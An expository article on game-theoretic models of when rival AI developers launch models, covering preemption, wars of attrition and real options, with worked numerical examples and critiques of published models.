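# When competing AI developers rush or delay a launch: game-theoretic models of release timing

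## Setting up the game: who launches, and what delay gains and costs

An AI developer that has trained a new model must decide when to launch it, meaning when to make it available to customers or the public. Waiting usually improves the model and leaves more time for testing, but it also postpones income, and a rival with a similar model may reach customers first. The rival faces the same decision, so each developer's best launch date depends on what it expects the other to do.

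Game theory studies decisions of this kind, in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. In a timing game, each player's main choice is when to act. The earliest timing games were duels, in which two opponents approach each other, their aim improves with every step, and each must decide when to fire. Park and Smith (2008) recall in *Caller Number Five and related timing games* that the RAND Corporation held a conference on them in 1949. Economists applied timing games to new technology at the start of the 1980s. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) asked when two competing firms would each adopt a cost-saving technology if adopting it might become cheaper the longer they waited. Several economists, most of them in 2026, have since put AI developers in the place of those firms.

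### Equilibrium at every stage of play

A strategy is a full plan of action, which for a developer includes the date it will launch if nobody has launched yet and what it will do if a rival launches first. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. For example, two developers may both launch in month 3, even though both would earn more if they both launched in month 8, because either one would lose by moving to month 8 alone. In some timing games, players use mixed strategies, which means they choose their dates at random, with odds that leave the rival indifferent between one date and another.

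Much depends on whether players can react to each other. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey by Hoppe (2002), describes Reinganum's model, in which they cannot, because each firm chooses its adoption date at the outset and cannot change it. A firm earns most while it alone has the new technology, less when both firms have it, less again when neither does, and least when only its rival has it. In equilibrium, one firm adopts early, the other adopts late, and the early firm earns more.

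Suppose firm A plans to adopt in month 6 and firm B in month 12. If A will adopt in month 6 whatever B does, B gains little by moving up to month 5, because it would have the technology to itself for only one month. But if the firms can watch each other and change their plans, A would not carry out its threat to adopt in month 6 regardless. Once B has adopted in month 5, A does best to wait until month 12, when adoption is cheaper. B can foresee this, so it expects seven months alone instead of one.

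Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when every player's plan remains a best reply at every possible later point in the game, even those nobody expected to reach. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, imposed this requirement on the adoption problem. With two firms, the threat that the rival would move first eliminated the early firm's extra profit and brought its payoff down to the follower's, which is the rent equalization of the title. They also showed that this result does not generally hold with more than two firms. This matters here because five of the eight models of AI competition in the first table below have exactly two developers, while the actual industry has more.

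AI launches mostly fit the version of the game in which developers can react to each other's launches, because a developer learns of a rival's launch immediately and can usually move its own date by days or weeks. Fixed dates suit decisions that firms must make long before the event, and Park and Smith give film releases as an example. A model of AI launches that uses fixed dates therefore needs a justification.

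### The leader's payoff and the follower's

In a two-player timing game, the developer that launches first is the leader and the one that launches later is the follower. Two curves describe most of the game. L(t) is what the leader earns if it launches in month t, and F(t) is what the follower earns if it responds as well as it can to that launch.

Both curves discount future income. A launch t months from now is worth e^(−rt) times the same launch today, where r is the monthly discount rate. For an AI model, r reflects both impatience and the model going out of date before launch. At r = 0.05, a launch one year away is worth about 55% as much as the same launch today.

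Preemption means launching earlier than one would alone, to get ahead of a rival. Players are tempted to preempt when L is greater than F. Park and Smith illustrate this with the game Grab-the-Dollar. Money lies on a table, and in each period a player can take it or leave it to grow by one unit. Both players would rather take a larger pot, but neither wants to leave it for the other.

In a war of attrition F lies above L, so each player prefers that the other act first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to describe two animals fighting over prey, where fighting harms both and the first to give up loses. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, define it by three conditions: following yields more than leading, following yields more than moving at the same time as the rival, and the payoff from leading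 falls over time. The third condition matters because, while L is still rising, a developer that holds back may simply be improving its product, as it would with no rival.

The curves can also cross. Leading may earn so little in the first weeks that following is better, while a few months later leading is better. The developers' incentives then depend on which payoff is higher at the date when L peaks. If L is higher, each developer wants to lead at that date and has a reason to launch just before the other. If F is higher, each would rather let the other go first.

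With three or more developers, the best position in the launch order may be in the middle, a possibility that a two-player model cannot represent. Park and Smith give the example of a radio station that awards concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. Listeners dislike waiting, so at first they are in a war of attrition, and then many of them call at once. They rush before the time when a lone caller would be most likely to win, because each tries to call before the crowd. An AI market would have similar payoffs if the pioneer had to explain the product and the fourth entrant found no customers left.

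### What each developer chooses

The analyst has to specify what each developer chooses before drawing these curves. Published models of AI competition differ on what that choice is more than their titles suggest.

Some of the models are about when to launch. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lets two firms pick any date, with quality rising until they launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) allows a launch in period 1, a launch in period 2, or none, and a firm that waits can run a beta test (a trial before release). In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work, and the winner takes almost the whole prize. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a single lab decides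 how long the defenders of computer systems have a new model before attackers get it.

Other models concern the pace of development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each of two firms set its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum, and a firm that pauses can start again. The companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) fixes the speed, and each firm chooses only when to stop developing for good.

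In a third kind of model, developers trade safety for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has each team choose a safety level between 0 and 1, once, but not a launch date. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

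| Choice variable | Model | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Qi | Any date |
| Launch date | Choi and colleagues | Period 1, period 2 or never |
| Launch date | Tan | When to deploy AGI |
| Launch date | Landolt and colleagues | Length of the defenders' head start (one lab only) |
| Speed of development | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment, with pauses allowed |
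| Speed of development | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop developing for good |
| Share of resources spent on safety | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Division between speed and safety |
| Share of resources spent on safety | Armstrong and colleagues | One safety level, which costs speed |

A result about one of these variables does not necessarily hold for another. The clearest example is the decision to stop development. In Qi's model, development ends at launch, so a firm that stops early releases a less finished and more harmful product. In *Racing to Ruin*, development itself creates the danger and firms keep earning profits after they stop, so the risk is lower if two firms both stop early. A writer who cites both models in favour of "slowing the race" therefore has to specify what should slow.

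Delay before launch is ambiguous in the same way. In Qi's model, a later launch brings a better model to market. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new capability earns nothing and stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time before deployment. They show that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for the two to hold development to a safe pace. A rule that delayed launches without restricting research might therefore be beneficial in Qi's model but harmful in theirs.

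To infer one variable from another, an analyst needs a further assumption, such as what quality a faster developer would launch at or how many months a given amount of safety work adds. The conclusion can depend mostly on that assumption.

### A developer with no rival

A claim that competition makes developers rush needs a yardstick, and the obvious one is the date a developer would choose if it had no rival. Qi gives a convenient formula. Let quality after t months of development be

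q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt),

where 1 is the best the model could ever become and γ (gamma) measures how fast work closes the remaining gap. With γ = 0.2 a month, quality is 0.18 after one month, 0.63 after five and 0.86 after ten, so the early months bring most of the gain. If the value to customers is proportional to quality, a launch in month t is worth

V(t) = e^(−rt) (1 − e^(−γt)),

measured against a perfect model launched today to the whole market.

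One more month of work raises quality by some percentage, and discounting takes away roughly r. The developer should wait as long as the percentage gain in quality is the larger of the two, and launch when they are equal:

γe^(−γt) / (1 − e^(−γt)) = r.

Rearranging gives e^(−γt) = r/(γ + r), and so the best launch date is

t* = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r).

With γ = 0.2 and r = 0.05 a month, t* is 5 × ln 5, or about 8.05 months. Quality is then 0.80, discounting leaves 0.669 of the value, and the launch is worth about 0.535. t* is the same for a developer already five months into the work, which has about three months to go.

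This curve is rather flat near its peak. Launching in month 6 gives up about 3% of the value and launching in month 10 about 2%, whereas launching in month 3 gives up 27%. A launch a few weeks before the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a rush.

The launch date is also sensitive to both rates. At r = 0.01, the lone developer waits about 15 months. Doubling r from 0.05 to 0.10 brings the launch forward to 5.5 months, and so does doubling γ from 0.2 to 0.4 with r held at 0.05. Quality at launch differs, however: it is 0.89 with faster development and only 0.67 with heavier discounting. Someone who saw only the launch dates could not tell an impatient developer from a fast one, and might mistake either for a developer under pressure from a rival.

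These values of γ and r are illustrative, not measured. The formula assumes that quality depends only on time, with no setbacks, and that a launch is final, whereas real developers keep updating models after release. The chance to repair a model after launch would make waiting less valuable, so the lone developer would launch earlier. Qi also assumes that safety improves predictably along with quality, which leaves out developers that do not know whether their models are safe.

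### What the lead is worth

A model with two developers also needs the leader's share s, the fraction of the market that the leader keeps after the follower launches. If s is above one half, there is a first-mover advantage. In Qi's set-up, the leader's payoff is L(t) = s × V(t). The follower can no longer launch first, so if the leader launched before the best date for a lone developer, the follower waits until that date and earns (1 − s) × 0.535.

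Choi and colleagues collect the arguments for a high s. Users supply prompts, corrections and preferences that a developer can use to improve the model. This data is especially useful for handling rare requests that nobody anticipated. A better model draws more users, who supply more data. Customers also face switching costs, because an AI agent that has learned someone's habits, or that a company has built into its daily work, is hard to replace.

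Their list also includes AI help with research, since a lab with better models than its rivals can build the next one faster. This is a good argument for being ahead in research but a weaker one for launching first, because a lab can use its best model for its own research without selling it. They add that the rising cost of the most advanced models shrinks the number of firms a market can support. That cost keeps newcomers out, but it gives neither of two developers that have already paid it much advantage over the other.

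There are also reasons to doubt a high value. Choi and colleagues, citing work by Hagiu and Wright, note that the data advantage may be weaker when rivals can obtain similar data or when learning saturates quickly, so that data from the millionth user adds almost nothing. Fast imitation also weakens switching costs, because if a rival can match the product within weeks, few customers will have built much around the original.

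Hoppe reports that Golder and Tellis, who studied 50 markets, found late movers more successful on average. Almost half of the pioneers did not survive. Earlier studies had left failed pioneers out of the sample, which made going first look better than it was. These findings are a reason not to estimate s for AI models from whichever pioneer dominates today, though they don't provide a value for s themselves.

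A sensible estimate of s separates the leader's head start from its lasting advantage. Suppose the leader has the market to itself for six months and then splits it evenly with the follower, so s is one half. If income is discounted at 5% a month, the leader still collects 63% of the market's total income. An analyst who estimated s from that total would get 0.63, even though the leader has no lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues give the early firm a period as sole supplier and apply its share only afterwards, while Qi applies a single share to everything the leader earns, so a figure suited to one model is wrong for the other.

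The remaining question is how many customers would switch to an equally good rival, and how much the leader's product has improved because of its users. The answer will be a range. The table below shows how much the answer can matter, using the benchmark numbers and a leader that launches in month 3.

| Leader's share s | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.155 | 0.321 |
| 0.55 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
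| 0.70 | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| 0.90 | 0.350 | 0.053 |

Leading at month 3 is worth less than following when the share s is below about 0.58. If the true value is 0.55, neither developer wants to lead that early. An analyst who assumes 0.90 will find leading worth more than six times as much as following, predict a rush, and perhaps recommend a law to stop it. With the opposite error, the analyst would miss a real rush. If the plausible range for s includes values on both sides of 0.58, the analyst can't tell from the model whether either developer would want to lead at month 3.

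Tan's model is at the far end of the scale, with a follower's prize close to zero, because it assumes that the first AGI would give its owner decisive dominance. The players then deploy even when they expect deployment to leave them worse off. Tan also shows that a sufficiently generous rule for sharing the prize removes this result. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed share and should not be applied to an ordinary launch, where customers can try a competitor's model the following month.

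Another weakness of Qi's formula is that shares depend only on the order of launch. A leader that launches in month 3 with a quality of 0.45 keeps its full share even against a follower that launches with 0.80. Hoppe cites a study of 13 drug brands in which second movers could overtake the pioneer with a better product. If s shrinks as the quality gap widens, very early launches are worth less than the formula implies, and an analyst should check for this before concluding that two developers will rush.

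## Testing for a rush: preemption

Whether a first-mover advantage leads to a rush depends on whether developers can respond to each other's plans. With the same costs and profits, firms that fix their dates in advance may adopt a technology many months later than firms that can react to each other.

### Dates fixed in advance

In Reinganum's model in *On the diffusion of new technology*, two identical firms choose different adoption dates, which they cannot change later. Invented numbers can illustrate why. Suppose a firm earns 5 a month while neither firm has the technology, 14 while it alone has it, 7 once both have it, and 2 while only its rival has it. Adopting in month t costs k(t) = 150e^(−0.1t), and both firms discount at 5% a month.

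Adopting first raises a firm's profit by 9 a month, from 5 to 14. Adopting second raises it by only 5, from 2 to 7. By waiting one more month, a firm saves the interest on the money it has not yet spent, plus the fall in the price:

rk(t) − k′(t) = 22.5e^(−0.1t).

This saving drops to 9 in month 9.2, when one firm adopts, and to 5 in month 15.0, when the other does. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own date. The early firm's earnings over all future months, discounted to today, total 109.9, and the late firm's total 93.5.

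The gap between the dates comes entirely from the difference between 9 and 5. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, showed that more than two identical firms, even in the limit of infinitely many, still adopt in sequence if each adoption makes the next one less valuable.

### Dates that respond to the rival

If the firms can watch each other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, whichever adopts second will wait until month 15. The firm that was going to adopt second can therefore take the better role of first adopter by adopting before the other's planned date of month 9.2.

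The firms keep undercutting each other until adoption is so expensive that being first is worth no more than being second. With these numbers, that happens in month 0.8, and each firm earns 73.7. The ability to react therefore leaves both firms worse off than if the technology had never been invented, since each would then have kept earning 5 a month, which is worth 100.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from getting ahead is small enough, both firms can instead wait and adopt together at a late date. In the example, lowering the lone adopter's profit from 14 to 13 a month is enough. If both firms wait until month 24, each earns about 108, while a firm that jumps ahead earns at most 107, because its rival responds in month 15 and the extra profit ends. The early rush is still an equilibrium too, so the payoffs alone don't determine which outcome occurs.

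The late equilibrium depends on what firms earn before they adopt. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, point out that it disappears if a firm's income before adoption is the same whatever its rivals have done. For AI, this distinguishes a developer whose popular model would lose customers to a rival's new one from a newcomer with no income to protect. In Qi's model, neither developer has income before launch, so there is no late equilibrium of this kind.

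### The rush in the benchmark example

The same reasoning applies to the AI example with γ = 0.2 and r = 0.05 a month, in which a lone developer launches in month 8.05 and earns 0.535. If the leader's share is 0.60 and developer A plans to launch in month 8.05, A expects to earn 0.321, which leaves 0.214 for developer B. But B could earn almost exactly 0.321 by launching a day earlier.

A would then have to move ahead of B, and so on. Leading is worth 0.311 in month 6, 0.271 in month 4 and 0.233 in month 3. All of these are better than the follower's 0.214, so no plan to lead at one of these dates is safe from undercutting. In month 2 leading is worth only 0.179, and a developer would rather let its rival go first. The undercutting stops in between, at the date T when

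s × V(T) = (1 − s) × 0.535.

With s = 0.60, the right-hand side is 0.214 and T is 2.61 months. One developer launches at that point, with a quality of 0.41. The other no longer has anyone to get ahead of, and finishes its model at 8.05 months.

| Leader's share s | First launch (month) | Quality at first launch | Second launch (month) | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.76 | 0.53 | 8.05 | 0.241 |
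| 0.60 | 2.61 | 0.41 | 8.05 | 0.214 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.19 | 8.05 | 0.134 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 8.05 | 0.053 |

Even a small advantage has a large effect. At s = 0.55, the leader keeps only ten percentage points more of the market than the follower, yet the first launch comes more than four months before the lone developer's date. At s = 0.50, the formula gives month 8.05 and there is no rush.

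If both developers waited until month 8.05, each would earn 0.267. The rush reduces each developer's earnings from that level by a fraction 2s − 1, which grows with the value of being ahead, from 10% at s = 0.55 to 20% at 0.60 and 50% at 0.75.

More patient developers also rush. If r falls from 0.05 to 0.01, a lone developer waits until month 15.2 to launch, but with s = 0.60 the first of two rivals still launches in month 4.2. The rush shortens development by 11 months, compared with 5.4 months at r = 0.05, because patient developers have more to gain from waiting.

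The formula gives the date of the first launch but not which firm leads. In Fudenberg and Tirole's equilibrium, each firm leads with probability one half. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg 2016) explains a technical difficulty with this result. Leading becomes more valuable just after month 2.61, so a developer is willing to launch at that moment only if the slightest delay would let its rival launch first. Ordinary random strategies in continuous time can't produce this, so Fudenberg and Tirole devised a special kind of strategy that imitates very short periods.

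Steg tested whether Fudenberg and Tirole's special strategies accurately imitate play in very short periods. He divided time into periods, found the only symmetric equilibrium, and gradually shortened the periods. The outcome approached Fudenberg and Tirole's, so the rush is not a product of their special strategies. With periods of any fixed length, Steg also found other equilibria, in which the firms take turns being the one that would adopt next.

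### Why the two developers do not launch together

Qi defines the preemption date in the same way and calculates it correctly. In his example, with s = 0.7, γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the date comes after 0.38 units of time, compared with 2.40 for a lone developer. But he then has both developers launch on that date, so he predicts that rival launches will cluster.

At the preemption date, leading and following are worth the same. Launching together is worth less than either if the leader's market share, s, is above one half, because developers that launch together split the market equally. With s = 0.60, a joint launch in month 2.61 gives each developer a payoff of 0.178, compared with 0.214 for following. Either developer would do better to let the other launch first and wait until month 8.

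Qi labels the preprint preliminary and incomplete, and other parts of it support the correct result. An earlier lemma rules out a joint launch before the lone developer's date. In both the worked example and the extension to unequal firms, the follower responds at that date. The two launches coincide only in the statement of the main result and in the forecast Qi draws from it.

The model implies a gap between launches, which widens as the first-mover advantage grows. The gap is 4.3 months at s = 0.55, 5.4 months at 0.60 and 7.0 months at 0.75. In Qi's own example, the follower takes more than six times as long as the leader. The forecast of clustered launches therefore does not follow from the model.

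A rush could follow from a different assumption about when the contest begins. If both developers are already five months into the work when each learns that the other has a similar model, the preemption date has passed. Launching together now gives each a payoff of 0.246, while following gives 0.214, so if one launches, the other does best to launch at the same moment. Both end up worse off than if they had waited until month 8.05, when each would have received 0.267.

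With s = 0.60, this happens whenever the contest starts between about month 3.6 and the lone developer's date. An analyst could explain simultaneous launches this way, but the launch date would then depend on what started the contest, and the explanation would not use Qi's formula for the preemption date.

### Unequal developers

Real developers are rarely evenly matched. Suppose developer A works at γ = 0.2 and developer B at half that speed, with s = 0.60. Left alone, B would launch in month 11. A would rather launch first than second from month 2.61 onwards, and B from month 3.7 onwards.

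A doesn't need to launch in month 2.61, because B is not yet a threat. It can keep improving its model and launch just before month 3.7, earning 0.260 instead of the 0.214 it would earn by following. The faster developer leads, and the rush is milder than between equals. Rent equalization fails because A keeps part of the value of being ahead.

Qi concludes the opposite, that the front-runner faces more pressure than it would against an equal. This comes from an error in his condition for the launch date, which sets A's payoff from leading equal to B's payoff from following. Neither developer has any reason to compare those two payoffs. In the example, his condition would have A launch in month 1.6 and earn 0.154, but A could earn 0.214 by following, and more than that by waiting until month 3.7.

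A developer may also be ahead because it started earlier. If B works at the same speed as A but began two months later, B's preemption date comes two months later, and A can wait until month 4.6. Each month of lead gives A one more month of development. With a lead of 5.4 months, A can launch in month 8.05, as if it had no rival. At s = 0.75, A would need a lead of 7 months, because B would be tempted to launch first with a much less finished model.

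A rival's slow pace eases the rush less than a late start does. Even a rival working at a quarter of A's speed forces a launch in month 4.7. This is because Qi assumes that a leader keeps its share however poor its product is, so a slow developer with a bad model is still a serious threat. If customers would leave a bad model as soon as a good one arrived, a slow rival would have less reason to go first and A could wait longer.

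These dates also assume that the lead lasts, and whether it does is the main question in the patent-race literature. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out. This depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog, or overtake the leader in expected time to discovery. Patent races are about research effort rather than launch dates, but the same reasoning applies. An AI developer that is five months ahead can't count on keeping that lead if one good idea could put its rival in front.

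AI developers also launch repeatedly, and today's follower may lead next time. Hoppe describes a model by Riordan and Salant in which firms can adopt repeatedly as technology improves. If the firms compete on price, the same firm makes every new adoption. If they compete on quantity, other patterns are possible, including one in which each firm's adoption prompts the other's. A model in which each developer launches only once can't distinguish between these patterns.

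### Three or more developers

Qi also argues that more rivals mean earlier launches. In his extension to N developers, the leader keeps the share s and the others divide the rest equally. With s = 0.60, a follower gets 20% in a market of three, compared with 40% in a market of two. The smaller share makes following less attractive, so developers are willing to lead sooner. In the benchmark example, the first launch moves from month 2.61 with two developers to month 1.04 with three and month 0.66 with four.

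This result comes from assuming that the leader's share stays at 0.60 however many rivals arrive. It also comes from assuming that all followers get the same share regardless of launch order, so nobody minds being third instead of second. Fudenberg and Tirole had already warned that their two-firm result does not generally extend to markets with more firms, and the contest for second place is an important reason for caution.

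*Investment in oligopoly under uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2009) models firms deciding when to enter a new market in which demand fluctuates but tends to grow. Each entry lowers profit for every active firm. With three firms, the two that remain after the first entry each want to be second instead of third. The second entry therefore comes earlier than it would in a market of two, where the follower can wait without another firm entering before it. This shortens the period in which the first firm has the market to itself, so being first is worth less, and the first firm enters later.

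The working paper that preceded the article, Bouis, Huisman and Kort (2006), illustrates the size of the effect with a numerical example. A firm enters when an index of demand reaches the firm's threshold, so a lower threshold means earlier entry. In one version, the formulas give a first-entry threshold of 2.21 with one firm, 1.40 with two and 1.51 with three, so adding a second firm makes the first entry much earlier and adding a third delays it slightly.

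The pattern continues in their calculations for markets with more firms. The first entry with four firms falls between those for two and three, the first entry with five falls between those for three and four, and so on, with the gaps shrinking each time. The first entry comes earlier with an even number of firms than with an odd number.

The order can change if the contest for second place is very intense. The first two firms then enter at the same moment, which can be earlier than the first entry in a two-firm market. Bouis and colleagues expect this when two firms would each earn almost as much as one firm would alone, but a third would reduce profits sharply. The effect of a third developer therefore depends on how much income falls with each new entrant.

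Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found this kind of clustering in a model without fluctuating demand. In their example, a firm earns 440 when alone in the market and 150 when three are active. If each of two active firms earns 240, the three firms enter at three different dates. If each earns 300, the first two enter together. The change occurs at about 280, above which being alone is not valuable enough to justify entering before firms start competing to be second.

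Preemption can thus cause simultaneous launches, but in this model only when there are at least three developers and the second to launch does little harm to the first. The second condition fits poorly with Qi's assumptions, since a large s means the leader is in a much better position than anyone else.

The same two economists recover rent equalization for any number of firms by assuming that a firm's income before it enters is constant, however many rivals have already entered. Because of this assumption, their result doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Tirole's warning. The assumption is reasonable for start-ups with nothing on sale, but it fits an established AI developer less well, because each rival launch takes customers from its existing product.

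*Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) showed that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, adding competitors beyond two does not make the first firm enter earlier. Qi's policy conclusion, drawn from his own result, is that a concentrated industry launches later and more safely. The older models support this for a move from one developer to two but mostly contradict it for a move from two to three, so the claim should not be used to argue for or against allowing a merger between AI developers.

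### Signs of a misapplied analysis

A preemption argument needs the payoffs from leading, following and launching together, each at several dates. The reward for winning is not enough to show that anyone will rush, because the follower may do nearly as well. The terms also need checking. Qi writes that his equilibrium has the flavour of a war of attrition, but in a war of attrition each player wants the other to go first, so a regulator who relied on that description would expect delay.

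If equal developers can react to each other, racing to launch first uses up the extra value of being first. A forecast of both a hard race and a winner that ends up much better off than the loser is therefore suspect unless the analyst explains whether the developers are unequal or something keeps the loser from launching earlier.

The benchmark formula also gives absurd launch dates. At s = 0.90, a developer launches after nine days of work, with a model at 6% of its possible quality, and keeps nine tenths of the market permanently. This result comes from Qi's rule that launch order alone decides market shares, so it is not a credible prediction of extreme haste. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a one-day lead earns only one day of extra profit.

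The model also requires that a developer can bring its launch forward when it sees a rival preparing to launch. If a long training run or a chip shortage fixes the date, Reinganum's version fits better.

Finally, competition can change launch dates even when no one is trying to launch before a rival. A rival takes customers away, which changes the value of launching at every date, an effect economists call business stealing. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, Schmidt-Dengler used data on American hospitals that bought magnetic resonance scanners to separate business stealing from preemption. Competition changed adoption dates substantially, but mostly through business stealing.

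A better test is to see what happens when the rival disappears. Hoppe reports a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if the threat of a rival had been speeding up adoption. The evidence from other industries is weaker. Karshenas and Stoneman, whose work is also in Hoppe's survey, studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected when it adopted.

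## Testing for waiting: when holding back is an equilibrium

A lone developer waits as long as its model is improving fast enough. It is harder to explain why two developers would both hold back finished models when either could launch tomorrow. Economists offer three explanations. A launch might prompt an immediate response from the rival that cancels its benefit, the second developer to launch might do better than the first, or the market might be too uncertain to enter yet. The reason matters because waiting benefits the developers in some of these cases and wastes their money in others.

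### When a launch would bring an immediate reply

The joint late adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole described requires the gain from getting ahead to be small. A faster response from the rival reduces that gain, because the leader has the technology to itself for less time.

In the adoption example with a lone adopter's profit of 14 a month, the best lead is worth 109.9, slightly more than the 108 from waiting together. Now suppose a firm earns 1 a month instead of 2 while only its rival has the technology. It then has more to gain from catching up, so it responds in month 13.2 instead of month 15. This reduces the value of the best lead to 103.6, so neither firm wants to adopt first. A launch that hurts the rival more can therefore be less attractive, because the rival responds sooner.

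To apply the test, an analyst compares the payoff from waiting together with the payoff from leading at each earlier date, given the rival's best response. If leading is better at even one date, joint waiting is not an equilibrium.

A rival's quick reply deters a launch only if it would take away what the leader gained. In *Real Options and Game Theory*, a guide for managers, Weeds (2002) distinguishes temporary advantages, which end when the follower arrives, from persistent ones such as customers' switching costs. The advantage is persistent in the benchmark AI example with s = 0.60, because the leader keeps 60% of the market even if its rival launches the next day. The threat of a reply therefore does not deter a launch. Joint waiting is more plausible between two established developers that could match each other within a week and would then split the market evenly.

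### When the follower does better

A follower may be able to copy the leader's product, undercut its price or avoid its mistakes, and may also learn whether such a model is safe. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) showed that a firm can benefit from its rival's discovery. It found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

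In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) found that research costs can also favour the follower. They found a waiting game at any level of cost for new production processes, but only at high cost for new products. In the product version, the leader sells alone for a while before the follower enters with a better product. If quality improves at no cost, the time alone is worth more than the better product, so the firms race. If research is expensive, both firms stop developing early, and the leader has little time alone to offset the follower's better product.

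A developer with a finished model has already paid most of its research costs, so high training costs don't show that two such developers are in a waiting game. The analyst needs evidence that launching second would leave a developer better off from this point on.

Suppose launching first is worth 10 at the moment of launch, and following is worth 15 after allowing for the time the follower needs to copy. A developer would wait if it were certain its rival would launch next week, but would launch today if it were certain its rival never would. So if the two developers are identical and behave identically, each one's launch date must be unpredictable to the other.

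Let h be the rate at which the rival launches. A developer that waits a short time dt gives up r × 10 × dt through delay. In return, it has a chance h × dt of following instead of leading, which is worth 5 more. It is willing both to launch and to wait only if these are equal:

h = r × leader's payoff / (follower's payoff − leader's payoff).

With r = 0.05 a month, h is 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 10% a month. Since either developer may launch, the rate of a first launch is 20% a month, which means an average wait of five months. There is a 37% chance that both are still waiting after five months, and if they are, the expected further wait is again five months.

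| Follower's payoff (leader's is 10) | Launch rate of each developer, per month | Average wait for first launch | Combined value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 2 months | 9% |
| 15 | 10% | 5 months | 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 10 months | 33% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 20 months | 50% |

Doubling the discount rate to 10% a month halves every wait in the table but leaves the losses unchanged, because the loss from each month of delay also doubles.

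Each developer's expected payoff in this game is only 10, the same as if it had launched immediately. Delay eliminates the whole advantage of following, much as rent equalization eliminates the advantage of leading in a rush.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* gives the general formula for the launch rate when payoffs change over time, −L′/(F − L), where L′ is the rate of change of L. In the benchmark AI example with s = 0.40, nobody launches before month 8.05, because the models are still improving quickly. The launch rate then climbs from zero to 6% a month in month 12 and eventually approaches 10%. On average, the first launch comes in month 16.3, about twice as late as a lone developer's.

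Adding developers can make the wait longer. If a third developer joins the game, and the first to launch still earns 10 while both followers earn 15, each developer leaves more of the risk of going first to the others. Each one's launch rate falls to 5% a month, and the average wait rises to 6.7 months.

### Why a follower's advantage may cause no delay

Besides random waiting, there is an equilibrium with no delay. If one developer is convinced that its rival will never go first, it does best to launch immediately, and the rival gains by waiting.

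The random version is less believable when the developers differ. Suppose following is worth 20 to developer A but still 15 to developer B. B's launch rate has to keep A indifferent between launching and waiting, so it falls to 5% a month. A's rate depends on B's payoffs and stays at 10%. A therefore launches first two times out of three, even though it has more to gain from waiting.

In many games with a fixed end, unequal payoffs rule out random waiting. It can be an equilibrium there only if leading stops being better than never moving at exactly the same moment for both players, which would be a coincidence unless they were identical. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) also challenges the usual focus on random waiting, in games where payoffs fluctuate during the wait and the players would receive different amounts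 for giving up.

The formula is therefore most useful for similar developers with no deadline. If one of them is visibly shorter of money or about to replace its model, an analyst should consider whether it will go first, which would make the five-month average a poor forecast.

### When the market is uncertain

Delay can also benefit a firm that has no rival. If the future is uncertain and a decision is hard to reverse, waiting lets the firm avoid committing to a market that turns out badly. Economists call the ability to wait a real option, by analogy with the financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy.

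A rival threatens the option to wait, because it may act first. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. Once a firm starts, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to make it gets the patent, leaving the other with nothing.

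In the later guide's main numerical example, research costs 100 and each active project has a hazard rate of success of 10% a year. The patent's value grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 25%, and the interest rate is 5%. A lone project would break even on average if it started when the patent was worth 130, but the formulas imply that a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth about 414. With two firms, preemption leads the first to start when the patent is worth about 161.

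Much of the option's value disappears as a result. When the patent is worth 130, the two research opportunities are worth 40 if one firm owns both, but only 12 in total if rivals own one each. With a hazard rate of 50% a year, the rivals' total falls to 1, since whoever starts first will probably finish first.

Raising the standard deviation to 35% reverses the outcome. The opportunities are worth 51 to a single owner and 47 to two rivals, who can now both hold back. They wait until the patent is worth about 994, whereas a lone firm would start at about 562.

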